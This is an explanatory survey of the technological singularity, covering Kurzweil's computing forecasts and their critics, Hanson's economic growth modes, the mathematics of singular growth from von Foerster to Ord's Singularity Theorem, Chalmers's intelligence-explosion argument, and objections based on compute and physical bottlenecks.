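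Kurzweil's later figures provide a partial test. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one about every sixteen months. This is slower than the yearly doubling of 2001, and he had expected the doublings to come closer together. His 2001 formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, though the comparison is rough because the two works may not count calculations in the same way. Computing power per dollar still grew exponentially, but apparently without the acceleration he had predicted. In 2001 he stressed that his graph curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2024 he described the trend as a roughly straight line but did not change his date for the singularity.

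Kurzweil does not tie the date to a very exact threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, whereas the 2024 book gives the figure as millions of times our biological computing power. The biologist PZ Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected that Kurzweil gives no reason for naming any date except exponential growth. Kurzweil's 2001 essay partly answers this by arguing that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves the date by about ten years. This defends his arithmetic, but it assumes that the growth continues and that computing power is what matters.

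### Objections and replies

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off in an S-curve. For example, a quantity might start at 1, double every year at first, and have a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it would be 31, compared with 32 under unlimited doubling, a difference too small to detect in ordinary data. After fifteen years it would be 970, compared with 32,768. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to forecasts that assume early exponential growth will continue.

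Kurzweil accepts that each technique follows an S-curve. He wrote that Moore's law was one such curve and would end by 2019, but that a new technique, such as three-dimensional circuits, would take over. He thought that physical limits on computation would not matter for a century or more. Computing has already switched techniques four times, which makes another switch plausible. But this doesn't guarantee that engineers will have the next technique ready when the current one stops improving, and a gap of twenty years would make his predicted dates wrong.

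Another objection concerns the milestones Kurzweil uses to show acceleration over billions of years, such as the first cells, the first humans and the World Wide Web. Sandberg describes a dispute over one such list, which the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled from various sources. Modis concluded that growth in complexity fitted a huge S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found progress doubling every decade. Modis replied by attacking the method and the independence of the data. Sandberg adds that people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, and that they can easily pick milestones that fit their expectations, even unconsciously.

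The usual chart of these milestones makes the problem worse. It plots how long ago each event happened against the gap before the next event, both on logarithmic scales. If a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points form a straight line heading for the present. A historian in 1700 who chose events in the same way would have found a line heading for 1700. Evenly spaced events would not produce this slope, so the chart contains some information, but people usually name a few events from prehistory and many from the last century. This objection does not apply to the computing data, because they are measured speeds and prices.

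Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the 2045 date in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these likely by 2045, mainly because of what he called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system such as the brain more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. Better scanning would not solve this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates the example of a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone.

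Kurzweil (2011, in *Kurzweil responds*) began his reply by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He also defended the idea that technology could follow a law. In the passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, he compared it to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is predictable although the movement of each molecule is not. The comparison shows that such a regularity is possible, but nobody has derived Kurzweil's curve from what inventors do, the way physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules.

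Kurzweil's 2001 essay addresses the slowness of science with the example of the human genome project. Critics had expected it to take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the time, but it finished slightly early. It is a good example of faster tools speeding up a slow project, though reading a genome is a more uniform job than explaining a brain. Allen's complexity brake has also turned out to matter less for AI than he supposed. The large language models that Kurzweil discusses in 2024 write code and pass bar exams, and nobody needed a detailed theory of the brain to build them. This counts against Kurzweil's 2001 essay too, since he thought reverse engineering the brain was the most compelling route to the software.

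### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interpreted the long record as a staircase. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few growth modes. In each mode the economy doubles at a fixed interval for a long time, and then it switches to a much faster mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote in 2008, gives these rounded figures:

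| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | not given |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 | about 60 times |

Hanson, unlike Kurzweil, argues that growth does not accelerate within a mode. He points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and that the data offer little support for the idea that growth has been speeding up recently.

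If a new mode followed the same pattern, growth would become 60 to 250 times as fast. Hanson writes that the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 and 250 gives between three weeks and three months. His shorter range better fits his 1998 paper, which estimated that industrial growth is still speeding up and will settle at a doubling time of about six years. He guesses the timing of the change by counting doublings. The industrial economy has already doubled more times than the farming or hunting economies did, so a change may be overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as an earlier era of animal brain growth did, the change would come by around 2075.

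Two or three past transitions are very little evidence, and the data behind them are thin. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and he inferred output from them. His model fit the data better than a smooth curve that accelerates to infinity, with an average error under 2 per cent compared with 10 per cent, but it also had more adjustable parameters. The blog post *a note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether the rapid growth of the last two centuries is a new mode or the latest part of a continuous acceleration.

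Hanson thinks another transition would probably come from a machine that can replace human labour, which he calls the economy's one permanent shortage. His preferred candidate is a computer copy of a human brain. The first copy might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth perhaps thousands. Since people could manufacture copies much faster than they can raise and educate children, the economy would grow very quickly even if the copies never became more intelligent than the people they came from. Yudkowsky also insisted in a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that a general economic speed-up and an intelligence explosion are separate theses.

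### Meanings outside the three

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and thought that most of the discussion fell into Yudkowsky's three groups. Some of the nine meanings do not fit those groups.

One version is a phase transition, a change to a new form of organisation. Single cells once combined into animals, and some writers expect humanity to combine into a kind of super-organism. The switches between growth modes in Hanson's model are partly of this type, which is why Sandberg calls the model unique in having several past singularities.

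In a complexity disaster, growth increases both rewards and instability until a crisis forces a change. Sandberg's example is a model of cities in which larger populations are more inventive per person but use up their resources. Each major innovation postpones a collapse, but the next innovation has to come sooner.

Other writers use "singularity" to mean an inflexion point, when progress is fastest and starts to slow down. A study of the history of physics put that point in 1925, so by this definition the singularity in physics would already have happened. Yudkowsky rejects this usage because it offers a definition but no argument about what follows from it.

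Sandberg also lists infinite progress in a finite time and the emergence of superintelligence. Superintelligence could emerge without acceleration. Machine intelligence could rise by the same amount each year from a very low level, attract little notice for decades, and then pass through the narrow range of human ability in a short time. People would experience this steady improvement as a sudden event.

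Which evidence is relevant depends on which version of the singularity is meant. Sandberg thinks historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction, because both concern something that has not happened before.

### Two test cases

Hanson says the Industrial Revolution was clearly an event worthy of the name "singularity". It fits the accelerating-change version, because output went from doubling every 900 years to doubling about every 15. Technology also helped produce more technology, as when steam engines pumped water out of coal mines and the coal fuelled more steam engines. It was not an intelligence explosion, because people designed the engines, and those people were no more intelligent than their grandparents. It was not a limit to prediction in Yudkowsky's sense either, since no superhuman mind was involved. A farmer in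 1700 could not have foreseen the railways, but counting ordinary failures of foresight would make many other events singularities too.

**Very fast, unintelligent machines.** Machines could trade, manufacture and fly a million times faster than people while only following rules that people wrote, and without being able to design anything. This would count as accelerating change if human engineers kept making the machines faster at a rising rate. If the machines stayed at a million times human speed, change would no longer be accelerating. Kurzweil's computing graph would show the gain in either case, because it measures calculations per dollar and not what the calculations achieve.

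There is no intelligence explosion in this world, because speed alone adds no insight. Vinge's example is a dog's mind run at very high speed, which would still not reach human insight. Yudkowsky's version of the limit to prediction doesn't apply either, because it requires minds smarter than ours.

People might still be unable to predict what the machines would do together. Sandberg describes a simple market model in which supply and demand repeatedly set the price. With some settings the price becomes chaotic, and a tiny uncertainty at the start grows exponentially until forecasting is useless. The model contains no intelligence. Fast automated weapons could become unpredictable in the same way.

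## The mathematics of runaway growth

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion build on one equation, which ties the speed of improvement to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r determines how much higher capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r, which is 2 when r is 1 and 4 when r is 2.

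If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. Growth can go on forever, but it falls behind any exponential. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at regular intervals and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a definite date in the model.

Suppose k is 0.5 a year and A starts at 1, so that all versions begin at the same speed:

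| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.75 years | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When r is 2, the solution is A = 2/(2 − t), and each doubling takes half the remaining time. A week before the two years are over, A is 104, and a day before, it is 730, so nearly all the growth happens at the very end. At three years the formula gives a meaningless value of −2.

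The exponent doesn't have to be close to 2 to produce a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, set k and the starting level to 1 and found that an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore still produces a singularity, but delays it until time 100.

### The population doomsday

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation of this kind in *Science*, with A as the number of people on Earth. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit had an exponent of almost exactly 2. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for data covering two thousand years. The equation had population becoming infinite in late 2026, and they gave the date as Friday,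 13 November. Their margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention.

He and his colleagues gave a reason for the exponent. Animals in a crowded space compete, so their populations grow more slowly, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive. The economist Michael Kremer later derived the same exponent from two more precise assumptions, which Sandberg sets out. The first is that more people produce more ideas, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. The second is that population rises until technology can only just support it. Together, these assumptions make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, which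 is the equation with r = 2.

Writers disagree about when the fit failed. Sandberg puts the break at 1970, while *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, puts it around 2000. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to that date, the population was still ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 *Science* item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

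Most of this disagreement disappears once we separate the size of the population from its growth rate. The equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and almost 6 per cent in 2010. The real rate started to fall in the 1960s, which is why Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the singularity was cancelled that year. But the population had grown faster in the 1950s and 1960s than the equation required, so the curve took decades to catch up with it. For 2020 the formula gave about 27 billion people, while the real number was under 8 billion. A month before the date on which the formula predicted an infinite population, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world's population was still finite.

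Anyone who tracked only the total population would have thought the model sound for about twenty years after its mechanism had stopped working. Someone who tracks only a graph of AI capability could make the same mistake.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of any limit on resources, and its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable fit by adding one. That fit is weak evidence that resource limits were the cause, because an extra term that slows growth will improve the fit whatever it represents. Resource limits also don't easily explain why birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food. Sandberg describes another correction, by Sergei Kapitza, who kept the growth law but removed the singularity by accounting for the limits on human reproduction. People can have only so many children, and they cannot have them at ever shorter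 intervals however good their technology becomes.

### The research equation

Alexander suggests that AI might restore the broken link by turning money into researchers. Economists already had an equation for the part of the loop that runs from researchers to ideas. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and several recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means efficiency, the amount of research work that AI systems do with each unit of computing power.
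- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers.
- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Economists call a value below 1 the stepping-on-toes effect, because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 52 per cent faster.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate by 24 per cent if β is 0.4, and by 43 per cent if β is 0.8.

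If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones argued that real technology has grown exponentially because a growing population made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

AI changes L. If AI systems can do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

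dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. If C stays fixed, growth is singular only when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next. If λ equals β, growth is exponential.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. Efficiency reaches about a thousand times its starting level after 5.8 years and becomes infinite in the model after 7.7. If β is 0.8 instead and everything else stays the same, the exponent falls to 0.8, the second doubling takes almost fourteen months, and the thousandfold gain takes about twenty years. There is no singularity in this case, even though AI still does all the research and every improvement still helps with the next.

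Several groups, including Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. The first example has a ratio of 1.5 and an exponent of 1.2, and the second has a ratio of 0.75 and an exponent of 0.8. The threshold is 1 on both definitions, but using the ratio of 1.5 as the exponent in the first equation would put the date far too early. Researchers have tried to measure the ratio, with very uncertain results.

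Even with agreed values, the date at which the model reaches infinity depends on how "doubling time" is defined. Li and colleagues worked an example with an exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The model reaches infinity in 16.65 months if that doubling time describes the initial growth rate, and in 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling. They offer these dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

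### Solomonoff and Moravec

A decade before Jones, the computer scientist Solomonoff (1985) described a loop of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He noted that the computer science community was halving the cost of computing about every four years. If machines were added to that community until they matched the humans in it, he argued, the halving time would fall to two years.

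In Ord's simplified version, once AI supplies the labour behind faster chips, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

Solomonoff's own model is a little more careful because it includes spending and keeps the human scientists at work. In one equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. In the other, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Once the community is large, the two equations together give growth roughly proportional to the square of its size, the same exponent as in the population equation.

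Solomonoff measured spending against the cost of machines equal to the whole human community. If each year's budget could buy one such set of machines at the starting price, the singularity would come after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by about seventeen years but doesn't prevent it, because falling computing costs eventually make up for almost any shortage of money. Solomonoff did not take the infinities in these equations literally. He thought their weakest part was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, since this had required a new technology each time.

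In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how much the singularity depends on optimistic assumptions. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. This leads to a singularity, but he thought the first assumption far too generous, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth became exponential when he made speed only proportional to knowledge, but the singularity returned when speed rose as the square of knowledge.

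The threshold is easier to see in Ord's version, where machines of each generation design the next. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the design times are 2 years, then a half of that, a third, a quarter, and so on. These times get shorter, but their sum grows without limit. The first hundred generations take about 10 years, the first ten thousand take almost 20, and infinitely many would take forever. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number, the times are 2 years, then a quarter of that, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, and infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total.

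Between these cases, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity. In Moravec's 2003 example, the rate of improvement is proportional to A(1 + log A). This gives double exponential growth, meaning that the number of digits in A grows exponentially. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one year, it reaches 10,000 in the next, then 100 million, then 10^16. If the logarithm is squared, growth does reach a singularity. Ord gives a plausible way the unsquared form could arise, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A.

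*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from super-exponential growth that never does. The simple power equation cannot produce the second kind, because every exponent above 1 gives a singularity. Genewein and colleagues add that only hyperbolic growth, the kind the power equation produces when r is above 1, leads to a true singularity. This is slightly too narrow, because Moravec's squared logarithm also leads to one, along a curve that rises faster than any hyperbola.

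In a mailing-list exchange preserved as *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers and people. In the research equation, β represents diminishing returns and λ represents the difficulty of coordination, but no symbol represents the time a round of improvement takes.

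### Improvement in steps

The equations with a rate dA/dt treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain in efficiency went straight back into research. Ord points out that a real loop works in steps, each lasting one generation time. A laboratory designs a model, trains it, tests it, and only then can use it to design the next one.

The difference is large even with the same numbers. In the example with r = 2 and k = 0.5, A reached infinity after two years. If the improvement takes effect only once a year, A is about 2.6 after two years, 6 after three, 24 after four, 324 after five, 53,000 after six and 1.4 billion after seven. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of steps, each of finite size, have taken place by then.

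Ord generalises this into what he calls the Singularity Theorem. For a loop that works in steps, growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
2. Capability rises without any bound as the rounds go on.

The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise it past that ceiling. If the generation times have a finite total and capability grows without limit over the rounds, then all the rounds are over by a certain date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

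Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level, so it grows extremely fast. But the generation times are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, which add up to an infinite total, so there is no singularity. In another example, the first round adds 1 to capability, the second adds a half, the third adds a third and so on, for a gain of only about 14 after a million rounds. But the generation times shrink very slightly faster than in the first example, which is enough to make their total finite, so capability reaches infinity in finite time.

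In a model with steps, then, a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds. People quote the doubling time far more often, but it can shrink without the rounds getting shorter. In the yearly example above, A's doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet every round still takes a year.

Li and colleagues reached a compatible result with a model in which improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and more often as capability rises. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good. Growth in steps can still produce a singularity, because the average wait between improvements can shrink towards zero. The condition for an explosion is the same as in the continuous equation, but there is a range of possible dates instead of a single one. If they add a fixed delay, however short, before each improvement can help with research, there is no singularity. In the version without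 randomness, the number of digits in A is eventually multiplied by λ/β during each delay. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a ten-digit number becomes a fifteen-digit number in that time.

### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the gains from better scaffolds soon run out. Improving a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues report that long training runs can now take three months or more, but they also mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

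Ord does not rerun Solomonoff's loop with such a floor, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, so after 3.75 years computing speed is 16 times its starting level. It then doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. At four years, when the original model reached infinity, speed is 32 times its starting level. It is 512 times that level after five years and about 540 million times after ten, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time.

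At Solomonoff's initial halving time of four years, a 16-fold gain would have taken sixteen years. With the floor, growth is no longer infinite, but each year still brings about sixteen years of progress at the old rate. Solomonoff thought a hundredfold growth in scientific capacity was likely, and compared it to presenting people with relativity, cars, nuclear weapons, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year. Ord gives a milder example, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and never accelerates it again, yet every year still brings a decade of progress. Knowing that the curve had no vertical asymptote would be little help to people who had to test those AI systems or write laws for them.

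The rerun also resembles the sequence of phases that Ord considers plausible. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. It becomes super-exponential while AI shortens the rounds, then exponential again, but much faster, once the rounds can get no shorter. Finally it levels off as capability approaches some limit. The second exponential phase requires each round to multiply capability by the same factor. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear, and if the factor kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even with a minimum round length.

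An observer living through rapid growth would find it hard to tell whether it was heading for a singularity. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, and 10 percentage points more each month after that. It would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and 81 million times after two, but this pattern has no singularity. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because a later slowdown or acceleration can reverse the result. In the random model of Li and colleagues, the expected wait gets shorter as the explosion approaches, but the uncertainty remains the same share of that wait, even for an observer who knows every parameter.

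### Efficiency is not intelligence

The equations don't specify what A measures, and that choice can affect whether growth counts as super-exponential. Ord notes that chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo ratings, the usual score for chess players. Because Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't change whether growth is singular, though, because if one goes to infinity at some date, the other does too.

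Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average time a system works between mistakes. As the system approaches perfect reliability on a fixed set of tasks, this time rises without limit, and at 100 per cent it is infinite. Even then, the system might be unable to do other tasks.

In the research equation with L = CA, A is efficiency. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast, but does not make them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, though he says nobody working with these equations has modelled that yet.

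Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating efficiency and capability as interchangeable. If only the total amount of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His model uses the same research equation but splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Because the tasks depend on one another, a shortage of work on some holds back the research as a whole.

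In this model, the tasks that only humans can do limit how much efficiency alone can raise research output. With the degree of dependence between tasks that Tadepalli uses, automating half of them could raise output to at most about six times what the humans would achieve alone, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90 per cent raises that limit to about 370 times. Capability alone is limited by computing power, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. If a company has a thousand researchers and enough computing power to do the work of a thousand more, letting AI do every task can at best double its output.

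An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the slower one limits the overall rate. In Tadepalli's simulations, which used estimates from recent AI progress, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of cases, and efficiency was usually the slower of the two. His model covers only AI labour, but the need for computing power for training or experiments could also slow the loop.

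## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The growth equations describe what happens if better AI systems do better AI research. Whether they would is a separate question, and the usual case for it goes back to Good's inference of 1965. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
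3. So that machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. The same holds for each machine in the series that follows.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step works as long as people designed the first machine. That machine is no better than the best one people can design, and it can design better machines than people can, so it can design one better than itself. But this gives only one round of improvement. For improvement to continue, each new machine must also be able to design one better than itself. Good gave no reason to expect that, and he used the word "unquestionably" at this point, where his argument has the least support.

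### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill the gap. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
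- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers kept the term narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater could be anything that prevents superintelligence. Diminishing returns, for example, would make the amplification premise false if they were severe enough, but they are not a defeater.

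After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three terms. The paper does define them, but only by comparison, and there is no unit for measuring how far a person's intelligence exceeds a mouse's.

Chalmers gave two reasons to accept equivalence. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, which set aside the objection that such a machine might lack real understanding or consciousness. He reasoned that a machine that behaved superintelligently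 would transform the world even without them. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Most of the dispute is now about the later premises.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be either, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because engineers can change the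 learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects the premise has to explain why progress would stop at the human level in particular.

The amplification premise describes the explosion itself. Chalmers supported it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence, or at least increases of a certain sort, always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His argument needs increases that are at least proportionate, and larger ones would strengthen it. If the thesis is true and people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and the 49th machine in the series will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

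If each percentage gain is instead half the one before, the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine is still better than its maker, but none exceeds the human starting point by more than about 21 per cent.

Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He thought the thesis's failure was perhaps the most promising objection to his argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on this objection.

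### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A statement like "10 per cent more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale. Many psychologists think people have a general intelligence that correlates with many separate abilities, but critics regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if general intelligence exists in humans, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

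Even if intelligence is a single quantity, the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on the logarithm of that scale, as with chess ratings. Chalmers accepted that the argument will succeed on some scales and fail on others, so he restricted it to scales that fit our ordinary sense of when one thing is far more intelligent than another.

He also offered a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming might be one. People must also be able to build a system with more of this ability than they have, and some ability that people care about, such as doing science, must rise along with it. If programming ability explodes and scientific ability rises with it, the argument works without a definition of intelligence.

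This avoids the problem of definition but leaves open the factual question of which abilities rise together. Chalmers found a link with science more plausible than a link with happiness or wisdom. He added that the link can be indirect, since a brilliant designer could be good at designing happy systems without being happy. Still, programs could become vastly better at writing programs while improving only slightly at other tasks, such as predicting wars.

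In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh made a related objection to the self-amplifying ability. He argued that believers in a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. AlphaGo, for instance, cannot design a better Go program. This is a good objection to inferring an explosion from high test scores, but it does not apply to a system whose task is AI research, because skill at that task is largely the same as the ability to improve it.

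### Whether design has to wait for the physical world

Good counted machine design as an intellectual activity, but it is only partly one. An engineer who designs a better chip must still have it made, and a researcher with a new training method must run it to find out whether it works.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this to argue that self-improvement will run into bottlenecks. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a great deal of energy. Parts of this process could go faster, but he finds it implausible that all of it will become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow part can delay the rest. Similarly, if a tenth of a program's running time comes from steps that engineers cannot speed up, the program can become at most ten times as fast.

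One reply is that the loop could run without mines or chip plants. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) point out that AI systems could become dramatically more capable through software improvements alone, running on existing chips. The loop would still need months of training and the computing power to test new algorithms, but Eth and Davidson conclude that there are possible workarounds for both. They suggest, for example, that each round of progress could shorten the next, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past.

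This workaround involves a tradeoff. If a laboratory makes training ten times as efficient, it can finish a three-month run in about nine days or use the same three months to train a system with ten times the effective computing power, but it cannot fully do both. Laboratories have generally preferred larger models, which is one reason large gains in efficiency have not made frontier training runs short.

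Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts between inputs when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, whereas if it is below 1, they are complements and the scarce input limits output.

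Suppose a laboratory starts with labour and computing power in balance, then gets a hundred times as much AI labour on the same chips. In the standard model with equal weights, it does about 30 times as much research if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, its research nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

The baseline version of Whitfill and Wu's model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so a software explosion could run on a fixed stock of chips. Their other version gave an elasticity of roughly zero, which would make the explosion stall quickly.

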